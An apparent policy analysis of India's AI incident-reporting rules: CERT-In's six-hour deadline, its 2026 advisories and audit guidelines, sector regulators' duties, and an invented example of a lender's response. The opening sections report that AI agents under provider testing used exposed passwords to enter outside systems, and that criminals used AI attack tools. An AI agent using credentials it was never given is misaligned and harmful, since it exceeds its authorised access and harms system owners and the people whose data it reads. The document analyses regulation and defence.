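A provider can discover an intrusion long after it happened. OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Forlini found that the company had not discovered or disclosed most of them until months later. The four incidents it added that week all took place in June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

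The six-hour rule permits such delays because it sets no limit on how long discovery may take. In the meantime, the agent, or anyone else who has found the same password, can return. This is a practical worry because CERT-In observed agents reusing an exposed credential in separate operations. An earlier warning would let the owner change the password.

Finding these incidents also takes a deliberate search. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, notes that Anthropic reported three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, about one in every 47,000. Staff who checked only a sample of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have found none.

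A provider that never searches its records will therefore rarely notice anything to report. A strict duty backed by a prison term could discourage providers from searching, because they would have six hours to tell a foreign government about any incident they found. This is the best argument for CERT-In's gentle wording, since the agency learned of these cases only because some providers had searched and were willing to tell it.

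But goodwill is a weak basis for a national reporting system. It works for companies that want a reputation for being careful, but a developer that cares less about its reputation can stay silent without consequence. Even willing companies can give an incomplete account. In September the American magazine Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, which outside researchers had uncovered. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged that there were other targets but had released details only of the attack on Hugging Face. The cases known to CERT-In are therefore a minimum, and nobody can say how many more there are.

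In cases like these, requiring companies to keep and review records of the agents they test on the live internet would help more than shortening the reporting deadline. Companies would also need some protection when they report what they find, or they would have a reason to review the records carelessly.

According to The Hindu's analysis, CERT-In told model developers to set up their research and evaluation environments to refuse outside connections by default. OpenAI said publicly that it had similarly blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all evaluation traffic. These measures should prevent many intrusions, but they can't be a complete answer, because a company that sells an agent for online research has to let it online at some point, and it is better to find a fault in a supervised test than after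 a customer has started using the agent.

### What security companies made of it

The day after the advisory, Business Standard asked four executives for their views. All four work for companies that sell security or IT services, so they gain if Indian businesses decide they need more of either.

Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, a cybersecurity firm, said that an intrusion through stolen credentials or unnecessary permissions is "invisible to any security measures". This explains fairly well why the victims noticed nothing, but "any" is too strong. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, and a company can look for an account that suddenly reads thousands of records or connects from an unfamiliar place.

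More usefully, Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, another security firm, said that businesses buying AI-powered defences should ask for concrete evidence that the product can recognise misuse of a valid credential and follow activity across several systems in real time. Trellix presumably expects to do well in such a comparison, but buyers should still ask every seller, including Trellix, for this evidence.

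Sunil Sharma of the British firm Sophos recommended treating each AI agent as a separate identity, giving it as few permissions as possible and keeping its logs. He also recommended that companies separate testing from live systems and rehearse an incident at 2 a.m. Most of this applies to an organisation's own agents. It would have been good advice for the providers, but an Indian company can limit the permissions of an agent it does not know about only by limiting what each of the company's passwords gives access to.

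Atul Arya, founder of the IT services company Blackstraw, would let agents handle low-risk, reversible tasks freely but keep a human involved in "anything consequential or irreversible". This rule probably would not have stopped the Indian intrusions. Opening a file looks minor, and a system that requires approval only for deletions or payments would have allowed it. The rule would need to count as consequential any use of a credential that nobody gave the agent.

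CERT-In found that the weaknesses behind all the recent agent incidents were conventional, so an organisation could start by finding and replacing its exposed passwords. This is cheaper than what the four were selling because it takes staff time but no new product. Better monitoring is still useful, because no company finds every exposed password and companies cannot report intrusions they do not detect.

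### Criminals who use AI agents

The second group of cases in the October advisory involved deliberate attacks. CERT-In found them through threat hunting, which means searching for signs of intruders without waiting for a report. Criminals had used publicly available AI attack tools in a campaign against Indian organisations for financial gain. CERT-In saw many copies of these tools running on infrastructure in several countries.

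The duty to report works as usual in these cases. The victim has to make the first report unless CERT-In finds the intrusion itself, because the attackers are criminals and no model provider is reviewing its tests. Some victims clearly knew of the attacks, because CERT-In observed that those who only partly repaired the damage were attacked again within days, on a larger scale.

In this campaign, AI tools cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Such an attack could be over before the victim's first report was due, even if the victim noticed it at once. This is a better argument for a shorter deadline than any of the cases the providers disclosed. However, even a very fast report would mainly help the next target, or the same victim before a second attack, and only if CERT-In acted on it quickly.

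On 20 November CERT-In published a further advisory, CIAD-2026-0062, also rated critical. It mentioned the earlier warning about agents under evaluation, but its new findings were about two other problems. One was payment fraud outside the financial sector. Attackers altered the business records or approvals that determine who gets paid, then let the legitimate payment process send the money. The victims included vendor-payment platforms and technology companies that support government-linked payments. CERT-In did not attribute these frauds to AI, so they should not be counted as AI incidents, although the same advisory also covers some AI incidents.

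Through separate threat hunting, CERT-In had found attackers using AI agents against businesses, technology providers, government organisations, universities and research institutes. This is a wider range of targets than the October advisory described, but CERT-In did not say how many attacks or victims there were.

CERT-In learned of the payment frauds from reports it received, but it had to search for the AI attackers. Someone usually notices when money has gone to the wrong account, while an agent that only reads records gives its victim no such signal. CERT-In's threat hunting did not find the agents under test either, and they were found by the companies that had built them.

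## How the duty is being tightened

In September, sources in the IT ministry said they were already tightening the reporting rules. The most relevant document since then is a set of guidelines on auditing AI systems, in which CERT-In repeats the six-hour deadline. It is unclear whether the guidelines bind anyone. A proposed rule for online intermediaries, a national database of AI incidents and an AI law could each change more. But the rule was still a draft in July, the database was only planned, and by December the ministry was a month late with its first paper on the law.

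### CERT-In's advice on AI-assisted attacks

CERT-In began issuing advice on AI-assisted attacks months before the ministry's promise. On 26 April it published an advisory, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", which it later described as covering "necessary mitigation actions", meaning steps organisations should take to protect themselves. The advisory does not seem to have changed the reporting duty. When CERT-In explained the duty to technology vendors in June, it cited the 2022 Directions as the source of the six-hour deadline and mentioned the advisory only in connection with defence.

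CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) is dated 25 May, a month after the advisory. Its 38 pages are mostly about preventing and detecting attacks, and one sentence restates the six-hour rule without adding to it.

The advice on preparation may improve reporting more than that sentence does. CERT-In recommends that organisations set up procedures for reporting and escalating incidents in the first seven days of a 60-day programme, and keep audit logs of their AI systems. A company without these procedures will probably miss a six-hour deadline, however clear the law is. But CERT-In only "encouraged" organisations to follow the blueprint, so these steps are voluntary.

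Some lawyers expected binding rules to follow. Walia, Chandra and Prakash (2026), of the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, wrote in June that the threat of an AI-enabled incident "may compel regulatory intervention from the Government in the near term".

### The vendor guidelines of 10 June

CERT-In asked for more in its next document, *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026). The guidelines apply to manufacturers and to foreign and Indian "technology providers" operating in India, including software vendors, cloud companies and businesses that supply applications or APIs (interfaces that let one program use another). A company that sells access to its AI model in India fits this description.

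The main addition is that vendors should tell their customers. Suppose a hospital rents an appointment chatbot, and an attacker takes over the vendor's administrator account. The 2022 Directions require the vendor to tell CERT-In, but not the hospital. Under the June guidelines, the vendor should do the following:

- notify the hospital "at the earliest possible stage", with a copy to CERT-In
- give both of them regular updates until the repairs and recovery are complete
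- share a detailed analysis "as soon as reasonably practicable", covering the root cause, the forensic findings, the state of the repairs and how to prevent a repeat.

Regular updates are for serious cases only, such as stolen customer data, ransomware or unauthorised administrator access. CERT-In's list of serious cases also includes "AI-assisted exploitation", so an attacker's use of AI is itself a reason for the agency to ask for more information.

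This is close to a system of staged reports, which would probably be the most valuable change to the six-hour rule, but it sets no fixed deadlines after the first six hours. "As soon as reasonably practicable" is about as vague as the "reasonable time" that CERT-In already allows for the rest of a report.

The guidelines also cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which CERT-In treated as optional to report in 2022. Vendors should now tell CERT-In and the affected organisations immediately about any flaw that scores 7.0 or more out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual scale. This suits ordinary software flaws, such as a chatbot server that anyone can access without a password, better than it suits AI behaviour. A model's tendency to use passwords it happens to find may be more dangerous than many software bugs, but it is hard to score on a scale designed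 for bugs.

CERT-In also wants vendors to give it and their Indian customers a "bill of materials" for AI, which lists the components in a product. If the list named the underlying model, the hospital could tell CERT-In which model its chatbot used. The hospital might not otherwise know this, and neither version of the incident form asks for it.

The document's legal force is doubtful. CERT-In calls it "guidelines / recommendations" and says that vendors "are advised" to comply, but also uses headings such as "Specific Obligations" and "Compliance Verification and Enforcement". The enforcement part contains no penalty. Under it, CERT-In and Indian customers may test a vendor's products and ask for its incident records, but a vendor that refused would not obviously break any law. Customers can make the guidelines binding by writing them into contracts, though a large bank could insist on this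 much more easily than a small clinic could.

The guidelines would also have done little for the organisations in the October cases, whose systems AI agents had entered during testing. The guidelines cover incidents "affecting deployed products or services", and a model under test is not yet deployed. The victims may not have been the providers' customers either. A duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent enters, whether or not the owner is a customer, would close this gap.

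On 30 July Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, told Parliament how the government was responding to AI-enabled threats. According to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), the measures he listed include the vendor guidelines, AI systems that detect malicious web domains, a certification programme in AI security, and exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. Exercises can help companies report faster without changing what they have to report.

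### The AI audit guidelines of 4 November

About six weeks after the ministry's promise, CERT-In published its Artificial Intelligence Security Auditing Guidelines. Business Standard reports that they require government and private organisations to report all AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours. Much of this was already law. *How CERT-In's latest guidelines will shape cyber audits in India*, an article by the consultancy Tsaaro on an earlier set of audit guidelines, lists the six-hour deadline and the rules on keeping logs for 180 days and synchronising clocks among the April 2022 requirements.

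| Subject | 2022 Directions | AI audit guidelines of November 2026 | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Within six hours | Within six hours | Nothing |
| Events | 20 listed types, including attacks on AI systems | "All" AI-related security incidents | Possibly a wider scope |
| Organisations | Companies and government organisations | Government and private organisations | Nothing of substance |
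| Logs | 180 days, for all computer systems | 180 days, for organisations conducting AI security audits | An explicit link to AI audits |
| Clocks | Synchronised on all systems | Synchronised across all AI components | An explicit mention of AI |
| Training data, prompts, configurations and system changes | Not mentioned | Others must be able to trace and verify them | A new demand |
| Risk tiers | None | Low, moderate, high and critical | A new demand |
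| Audit | Not covered | Nine domains | New compared with the Directions |
| Penalty | Prison for up to a year, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both | None stated | Nothing to enforce the new demands |

The word "all" could widen the duty to report. If CERT-In now expects a report of every AI-related security incident, however small, it no longer applies the four criteria in its 2022 FAQs to AI. The wording might also cover events outside the 20 listed types, such as an agent using a valid account to cancel forty orders without being asked.

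On a more modest reading, CERT-In was reminding companies of a duty they already had. Before the guidelines appeared, Chambers had described AI-related cybersecurity incidents as reportable within six hours. The modest reading is also legally safer, since a company could be prosecuted for ignoring the wider reading only if CERT-In had issued the guidelines as a direction.

**Risk tiers.** Organisations in every sector must classify each of their AI systems by risk. Business Standard lists the factors as the severity of an AI-related security incident, how independently the model or agent makes decisions, how sensitive and exposed the data is, and whether the organisation could reverse the damage or recover the data. Severity presumably means how bad an incident could be, because most systems will not have had one when they are classified. A chatbot that answers questions about a canteen menu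 would be low risk, while an agent that pays suppliers would rank much higher because it acts without approval and payments can be hard to recover.

Business Standard also reports that the tier depends on how deep, frequent and independent the audit is. It would make more sense for the tier to determine the audit, so that riskier systems get more thorough ones. The tiers do not seem to affect the reporting deadline, so an incident involving the canteen chatbot would have to reach CERT-In as fast as one involving the payment agent. CERT-In could have used the tiers to decide which incidents need a fuller report later.

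The nine audit domains include governance and accountability, data handling and quality, model risk management, bias and fairness, and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result). Organisations have to cover all nine, whatever the tier of their systems.

The audits therefore cover more than the reporting duty does. CERT-In has accepted that failures such as a biased credit model belong in an AI security audit, but has not required companies to report them. This division seems sensible, provided that someone outside the company reads the audit.

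**Prompts and system changes.** Under one new demand, others should be able to trace and independently verify a system's training data, configurations, prompts and changes. This is the new demand most likely to improve incident reports, because the records would contain some of the details that the incident form leaves out, such as an agent's instructions, and would show whether anyone had recently altered the agent. A company that already keeps these records could answer in hours an investigator's questions that it might otherwise never be able to answer.

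How much a company has to keep depends on what "prompts" means. The word can mean the standing instructions a company gives its model, or everything users type into it. Prompts appear beside configurations and system changes, so the narrower meaning seems more likely. It would also be better for privacy.

CERT-In wants these records kept, and the guidelines would make it easier for companies to write a good incident report. But as far as the published accounts show, CERT-In has not told companies to include the records in their reports.

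### Whether the audit guidelines bind anyone

Hindustan Times noted that the guidelines do not state which legal provision CERT-In used, when they apply or what happens to organisations that do not follow them. These gaps matter mainly for the new requirements, because the 2022 Directions already require the six-hour deadline and the 180-day logs. A company that refused to classify its AI systems or trace its prompts could reasonably ask which law required it to do so. Without a start date, it could also argue that the requirements did not apply yet.

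CERT-In was apparently clearer about its authority a year earlier. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, the agency issued its general guidelines on cybersecurity audits in 2025 under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. Even that leaves some doubt, since section 70B contains the power to issue both guidelines and binding directions. The idea of AI audits also predates November. Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean* lists AI system audits among the specialised audits that the 2025 guidelines cover.

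The guidelines could still change behaviour. An auditor who checks how a company handles AI incidents may ask the company to show when it noticed each one and when it told CERT-In. Few companies seem to have been asked this since 2022. If auditors ask routinely, companies could find the old deadline harder to ignore, even without a change in the law. But a company that pays for its own audit has some influence over how thorough the auditor is, and the effect will be small if the results stay inside the company.

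### The proposed rule on ministry advisories

A draft amendment to India's rules for online intermediaries could give the ministry's guidance more force. It would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard procedures, codes of practice and guidelines, according to *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a list of AI rules by the law firm AZB & Partners. The public could comment until 7 May 2026, and the tracker still listed the amendment as a draft in early July.

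Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, which is protection from liability for what their users post, if they meet conditions that include due diligence. The draft would make following the ministry's guidance part of due diligence. A social media company that ignored an advisory could therefore lose safe harbour and become liable for its users' unlawful posts, though ignoring the advisory would not in itself lead to a fine.

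The draft would let the ministry publish a guideline requiring intermediaries to report AI incidents, perhaps with a list of required details or a series of deadlines. It adds no such duty itself. Issuing a guideline would be quicker than passing a law, and for a large platform, losing safe harbour could cost more than the 10-million-rupee fine for disobeying CERT-In.

It would be an awkward tool for this purpose, though, because many of the companies that matter most may not be intermediaries. A bank is not acting as an intermediary when it uses an AI agent to process loans. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reported that whether a chatbot service is an intermediary depends on what it does. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) took the view that safe harbour would not apply to many AI systems that generate or modify content. If that is right, the providers of those systems have no safe harbour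 to lose, so the threat of losing it would not affect them.

The draft also refers to guidance from the ministry. CERT-In is part of the ministry but has its own powers under the Act, so lawyers could dispute whether a CERT-In guideline counts. The ministry would have to issue each document in writing and state its legal basis and the class of intermediaries it covers. As Hindustan Times describes them, the November audit guidelines would not meet these requirements because they name no legal basis.

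This last requirement is the best feature of the draft because it would spare companies much of the guessing that CERT-In's recent documents have caused. The main objection is that officials could create duties for a whole industry without going to Parliament or even amending the rules. Critics made a similar objection to the 2022 Directions. Stating a legal basis would answer this objection only if courts were willing to check that the basis was sound.

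### The AI incident database

The most developed official plan for collecting reports of AI harm is the national database that the governance guidelines recommended in November 2025. The drafting committee wanted to learn what types of harm AI causes in India, how AI contributes to them, when they usually occur and what their main causes are. It used the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident, which is almost the same as the one in the IIT Madras proposal but lists fewer harms. The database would therefore cover much more than CERT-In's duty does, including failures such as a biased credit model.

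The database would be federated, like the one that CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, had proposed shortly before. Sector regulators or other authorised bodies would run the local databases in a common format, so a researcher using the national system could, for example, compare the banking regulator's reports about credit models with reports about insurance. The main difference is that the IIT Madras proposal would make organisations report, while the committee wanted to encourage voluntary reporting, with confidentiality and "without the threat of penalties".

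A good argument for leaving out penalties is that a company that has found a strange fault in its model may be willing to describe it if nobody will punish it, and these details are more useful in the database than knowing who was to blame. But companies with the most to hide would probably report least, so the database would underestimate the harms caused by careless companies. Reports from the public, which the committee wanted to accept, would help fill this gap, at least where the harm is visible.

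The committee also recommended using CERT-In's existing reporting system to monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors, and adding classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks to the databases. This could undermine the promise of confidentiality. If a company voluntarily reports to a database that its agent entered another firm's server, but has not told CERT-In, it may have committed an offence by missing the six-hour deadline, and its report would be evidence of that. Unless the government decides what CERT-In may do with such reports, a careful lawyer would advise the company to report nothing, or only harms unrelated to security.

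Progress appears to have been slow. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February, lists groundwork for the database as a short-term step and its operation as a medium-term one, without dates. Because the database existed only as groundwork in February, it could hardly have been what the ministry's sources meant in September when they said that an obligation to report "exists". It also could not tighten that obligation by itself, because nobody would have to use it.

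The committee wrote that some voluntary measures could become mandatory as the industry matures, with regulators enforcing them. It also wanted monitoring, audit trails and reporting protocols in critical sectors to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems. But it did not say who would have to report a loss of control, or how soon. The following month, the Press Information Bureau (2025) described the guidelines as "principle-based and not prescriptive", and said that sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement.

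### The promised consultation paper and an AI law

A new law could go beyond CERT-In's present powers. Parliament could define an AI incident, require reports of harms unrelated to computer security, and protect companies that report incidents in good faith. It could also settle which duties fall on the developer of a model and which on the company using it. The governance committee had already recommended amending the Information Technology Act to clarify these roles.

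The government's view of new AI laws changed quickly during 2026. In December 2025 it preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter from an association of privacy professionals. The February summary of the governance guidelines treated new laws for emerging risks as a long-term measure. But on 9 July S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, said the government would start discussions with interested groups and start drafting AI regulation. IAPP took this as a sign of more than a routine consultation.

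On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS reported that he wanted it to focus on safety, which he called "the most important point". Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of India's future regulatory framework for AI. Vaishnaw also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution", the ministry's term for building legal requirements into the technology itself. For incident reporting, this might mean, for example, that AI agents automatically keep a record that nobody can quietly edit.

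*India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists the consultation paper's themes as safety, a human-first approach, skills, inclusivity and restricting harm. Incident reporting was not one of the announced themes, though it could come under safety or restricting harm. Vaishnaw also said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. The government could leave safety mainly to companies and still require them to report incidents.

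The minister went further on 23 October, eight days after CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under test had entered Indian systems. He told a New Delhi conference that the risks of AI now warranted a law and that consultations would start in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The October cases may have influenced him, but he had promised the paper before CERT-In disclosed them.

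The month ended on 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was late and that the ministry had cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concerns about AI and encryption.

This is a reasonable excuse for a short delay, since if new models have changed what attackers can do, the advice in a paper written in October might be poor by December. It is a bad reason for a long delay, because there will always be another advanced model to wait for. It is also weaker for incident reporting than for most other parts of AI regulation. The government might need to understand a model well before deciding what it may be used for, but it can ask companies to report failures before it understands them, and the reports would help it learn.

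Even if the ministry publishes the paper soon, a binding law will take much longer. The public has to comment, officials have to draft a bill and Parliament has to pass it. If Parliament leaves the reporting details to later rules, as it did with the Information Technology Act, companies could wait longer still.

### How much of the September promise the government has kept

The sources promised to tighten the "norms, timeframe and content" of reports. By early December the government had taken few public steps to do this, and none was clearly binding.

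The first reporting deadline is still six hours, which CERT-In repeated in May, June and November. The only later stages it has described for vendors in general are in the June guidelines. Those stages have no fixed deadlines, and the guidelines were published before the promise.

**Content.** The November guidelines ask companies to keep better records of their AI systems. This is useful preparation, but the guidelines don't require a report to include the model, the agent's instructions or its action log.

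CERT-In has stated more plainly that AI-related security incidents are reportable. Companies that had not realised this may now report more such incidents. CERT-In has not clearly extended the duty to other failures of AI systems.

The 2022 Directions appear not to have changed. CERT-In repeated the six-hour rule to every organisation that uses AI in its November guidelines, which would have been odd if it had been about to replace the rule. There is also weaker evidence from the menu on CERT-In's *Advisories* page, which in late November had a "new" label beside the AI audit guidelines but none beside the directions under section 70B. A web label has no legal meaning, and CERT-In could revise its incident form with little publicity.

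The sources may have meant the audit guidelines when they said, "we are already doing that". CERT-In was probably working on them in September, given how much they cover. If the sources meant the guidelines, the statement was true, but the tightening was much more modest than it sounded. Officials may also still be preparing a new direction. Six weeks was not long to write one, and even by December the ministry had had less than three months.

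CERT-In set the six-hour deadline in 2022 without a new law, and it could use the same power to add AI questions and later deadlines for security incidents. The consultation paper's delay therefore does not explain why there is no stricter reporting rule. Parliament would need to act mainly if the government wanted reports of harms outside cybersecurity, or stronger protection for companies that report their own mistakes.

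## What a company has to do when an AI incident happens

A company that has an AI incident in India may have to report it to authorities besides CERT-In. Banks, stockbrokers and phone companies also report to their own regulators, and from May 2027 companies in every sector will have to tell people when a breach affects their personal data.

### Other reports the same event can trigger

The entries for insurers and protected systems follow Chambers.

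| Who receives the report | Who has to report, and what | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India | Banks and all but the smallest non-bank lenders: cyber incidents | Six hours from detection | Yes |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | Stockbrokers, fund managers and other securities firms: cyber incidents | Six hours by email, 24 hours on SEBI's portal | Yes |
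| Insurance regulator (IRDAI) | Insurers and insurance intermediaries: cyber incidents | "Rapid" reporting, to CERT-In as well | Yes |
| Central government, through the Department of Telecommunications | Telecom companies: events that put telecom cyber security at risk | Six hours | Yes, under the 2024 rules |
| National centre for critical infrastructure (NCIIPC) | Operators of "Protected Systems": any incident affecting them | Six hours | Yes |
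| Affected people | Any company that decides why and how to use their personal data: personal data breaches | Without delay | No, from 13 May 2027 |
| Data Protection Board | The same companies and breaches | A description without delay, details within 72 hours | No, from 13 May 2027 |

Lenders have a wider duty to the Reserve Bank than to CERT-In. The Reserve Bank of India's (2026) directions for non-bank lenders, which took effect on 31 July, define a cyber incident as an event that harms the cybersecurity of data, devices or systems, "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". Outages count because the definition of cybersecurity includes availability. If an AI agent crashed a lender's website with too many requests, the lender would have to tell the Reserve Bank, though CERT-In's list may not cover such a crash.

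The directions also define integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A lender might therefore have to report a botched update that makes its credit model produce wrong scores. It is less clear whether a lender would have to report a model that has treated some districts unfairly since it was installed, because no particular event has damaged the data or the system.

Non-bank lenders in the lowest regulatory tier with assets below 5 billion rupees don't have to report under these directions, but they still have to report to CERT-In. Housing finance companies report to the National Housing Bank instead of the Reserve Bank of India. Separate Reserve Bank directions give credit bureaus six hours to report, the same as lenders, so if an agent uses a lender's account to get into a bureau's records, the lender and the bureau may both have to report.

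SEBI requires two reports of the same incident, an email within six hours and an entry on its reporting portal within 24, according to an exchange's copy of SEBI's August 2026 circular. Chambers adds that stockbrokers must also tell their stock exchange or depository within six hours, and that securities firms have 24 hours to report incidents outside the 2022 Directions.

Companies are most likely to get the data protection duties wrong at present. These duties come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), but the rule on breaches only starts 18 months after publication. DPDP Wiki's *Rule 7*, a page on a reference site, gives the start date as 13 May 2027, and Anandan (2026), in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, gives the same date for the whole data protection act. Chambers includes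 the 72-hour report in its list of reporting timelines, although it says elsewhere that the act takes full effect by May 2027. A company that copied the list into its incident plan would include a report that it does not yet have to file.

The Board could do little with an early report. It still had no chairperson or members on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), although the ministry had invited applications in May.

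Once the rule starts, it will apply to "any personal data breach", however small. The company will have to tell each affected person what happened, what it may mean for them, what the company is doing about it, how they can protect themselves and whom to contact. It will have to give the Board a fuller account, including any findings about "the person who caused the breach". If an AI agent caused the breach, the company would presumably name the business that was running it. Penalties under the act can reach 2.5 billion rupees (about 27 million US dollars), 250 times the maximum fine for disobeying CERT-In. Public bodies may avoid some of these requirements, since Anandan notes that the government can exempt entire agencies.

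### An invented example, hour by hour

At 10:00 on a Tuesday in December 2026, a non-bank lender in Pune receives an email from a model provider in San Francisco. According to the email, one of the provider's agents found a password for the lender's customer database on a public website during a test three weeks earlier, logged in and read some records. The provider's staff noticed this in their logs at 09:00 on Monday in San Francisco, which was 22:30 in India. The lender keeps its database in India, is large enough to fall under the Reserve Bank's fuller set of rules, and has never bought anything from the provider.

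| Report | Due, in Indian time |
|---|---|
| Provider to CERT-In | 04:30 on Tuesday, on a literal reading of the 2022 Directions |
| Lender to CERT-In | 16:00 on Tuesday |
| Lender to the Reserve Bank | 16:00 on Tuesday |
| Lender to affected customers | No duty yet under the data protection rules. From 13 May 2027, without delay |
| Lender to the Data Protection Board | No duty yet. From 13 May 2027, a description without delay and details by 10:00 on Friday |

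The provider may therefore have missed its deadline before it wrote to the lender, although CERT-In has called such reports voluntary and might not object. The lender more clearly has six hours to tell CERT-In, because someone has told it of an incident. The Reserve Bank's time limit runs from "detection", which does not obviously include an email from a stranger. But a lender would be taking an unnecessary risk if it counted the time only from the end of its own investigation.

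**10:00 to 11:00.** The first danger is that the email doesn't reach anyone who understands it. If the provider sent it to the customer service address, it could sit among complaints about loan repayments until the next day.

Whoever reads the email has to check whether it is genuine, since criminals also send fake breach notices to trick staff into opening attachments. The lender should call the provider on a number from the provider's own website. Meanwhile, it can change the password and copy the relevant logs, because neither step will do much harm if the email is a hoax. If the lender is still unsure as the deadline approaches, it should report anyway, because the duty covers suspected incidents too.

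**From 11:00 to 14:00**, the lender's staff search its logs for the account's logins on the dates in the email. The lender should still have these logs, since only three weeks have passed. If the logs show logins from the provider's IP addresses, the staff have confirmed the intrusion.

They should also look for logins from anywhere else. The password was on a public website, so other people may have used it, and the provider can't tell the lender whether they did. A criminal who copied the whole database would be a much bigger problem than the agent.

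**14:00 to 16:00.** By now the lender may know which account the agent used, when it logged in and which database it entered. It may not know which customers' records the agent read, because a system can log each login without logging every record a user opens. It almost certainly does not know why the agent used the password or whether the provider still has copies of the data.

For a first report, it is enough for the lender to tell CERT-In that an AI agent belonging to a named provider entered its customer database, that the lender has changed the password and kept the logs, and that the number of customers affected is unknown. The lender submits much the same information to the Reserve Bank through DAKSH, the central bank's online supervision system.

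**After 16:00**, the lender must analyse the incident's severity, impact and root cause, with forensic help if necessary. The Reserve Bank's directions require this analysis, as well as plans for telling the lender's board, senior management and, "as required", customers. The data protection rules do not yet require the lender to tell customers. But silence would be hard to justify if the records contained identity documents or bank details, because customers can only watch for fraud if they know about the breach.

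If the same email arrived in June 2027, telling the customers would probably be the hardest task. The lender would have to contact each affected person without delay, but might not know who they were. The rules require only a notice "to the best of its knowledge", so the lender could begin with the customers it was sure were affected. If the provider did not send a list of the affected records, the lender might have to warn everyone in the database.

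The duty will begin when a company becomes aware of a breach, so it may also cover some intrusions from before the rule takes effect. If one of the Indian organisations in CERT-In's October advisory first learns of its intrusion after 13 May 2027, it arguably has to tell the people whose data the agent read. The organisation could argue that the rule does not apply to these earlier breaches, and the text does not settle the point.

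If the same password also opened the database of the lender's stockbroking subsidiary, and the subsidiary received the email at the same time, it would have to report to CERT-In, email SEBI and tell its exchange or depository by 16:00. It would then have to file a report on SEBI's portal by 10:00 on Wednesday. Including the lender's two reports, the group would have to make at least six reports about the same password within 24 hours.

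### What the lender needs from the provider

The lender's most useful source is the provider, which has the agent's own records. It should ask for:

- the account and IP addresses the agent used, and the times of its logins, with the time zone
- a list of the records it read, and whether it changed any
- the location of any copies, who can see them and whether any have gone into training data
- the page where the agent found the password, and whether other agents used it
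- the model's name and version, the agent's instructions and its action log
- whether the provider has told CERT-In, and when
- the name and number of someone who can answer questions during the Indian working day.

The lender's six hours run from 20:30 on Monday to 02:30 on Tuesday, San Francisco time, so the engineers who understand the logs may be asleep for much of that period.

The lender will also want the provider to delete its copies of customer data, but it should not ask too soon, because those copies may be the only reliable evidence of which customers the agent's visit affected. The provider should first restrict access to the copies and give the lender a list of the affected customers. It should delete the copies only once the lender and any investigators no longer need them.

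The provider could refuse all of this, because the two companies have no contract and the 2022 Directions do not require it to help the victim. CERT-In could demand the information for its own investigation, but that would take longer than six hours.

### If the provider is also a supplier

The lender's deadline could be much earlier if the provider already worked for it, for example by running a customer service agent that accessed loan records it wasn't supposed to. The Reserve Bank of India's outsourcing directions (2025) require lenders in its middle tier and above to report within six hours of detection *by the service provider*. In the example, the provider detected the incident at 22:30 on Monday, so the lender's report would have been due at 04:30 on Tuesday, five and a half hours before the lender heard about the incident.

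The lender could not excuse itself by blaming the provider, because outsourcing does not reduce a lender's obligations under the same directions. The lender has to make sure its suppliers tell it about incidents in time. It must also notify the Reserve Bank "immediately" if confidential customer information leaks.

The directions therefore require the contract to list the incidents that the supplier has to report, give the lender access to relevant logs and alerts, make the supplier liable for its subcontractors and allow the Reserve Bank to inspect the supplier. Lenders had to bring existing contracts into line by 10 April 2026 at the latest. King Stubb & Kasiva's *RBI's Outsourcing Directions, 2025* interprets the directions as requiring suppliers to report data breaches immediately, and warns that standard technology contracts often do not disclose layers of subcontractors. A chatbot company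 that rents its model from another company is a typical case. If the model's developer notices the problem first, the warning has to pass through two companies before it reaches the lender.

It is unclear whether these rules cover a rented AI model. They apply to material outsourcing of IT services, including cloud computing, but exclude software that a lender takes on a licence or subscription. A model that a lender pays for monthly and uses over the internet seems to fit both descriptions. A careful lender would put the notice terms in the contract either way, since it will need the information.

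The law gives companies outside finance less help. The data protection rules will require a company's contracts with its data processors to provide for reasonable security, but they do not expressly require a term on reporting breaches, so a retailer or hospital would have to ask for one.

### Four kinds of company

The 2022 Directions require little preparation beyond logs and a contact person. They do not require a written incident plan, though the Reserve Bank requires written response procedures from lenders in its middle tier and above. Most of the second column is therefore sensible preparation rather than a legal requirement. The third column is a forecast based on changes the ministry might make.

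| Company | What it should have ready | What tighter reporting rules might add |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model provider | Logs of its agents in tests as well as in customers' hands, staff who review them, a contact for CERT-In, and a way to find and warn the owner of any system an agent enters | Most of the new questions about the model, and a fixed date for results of tests to reproduce the behaviour |
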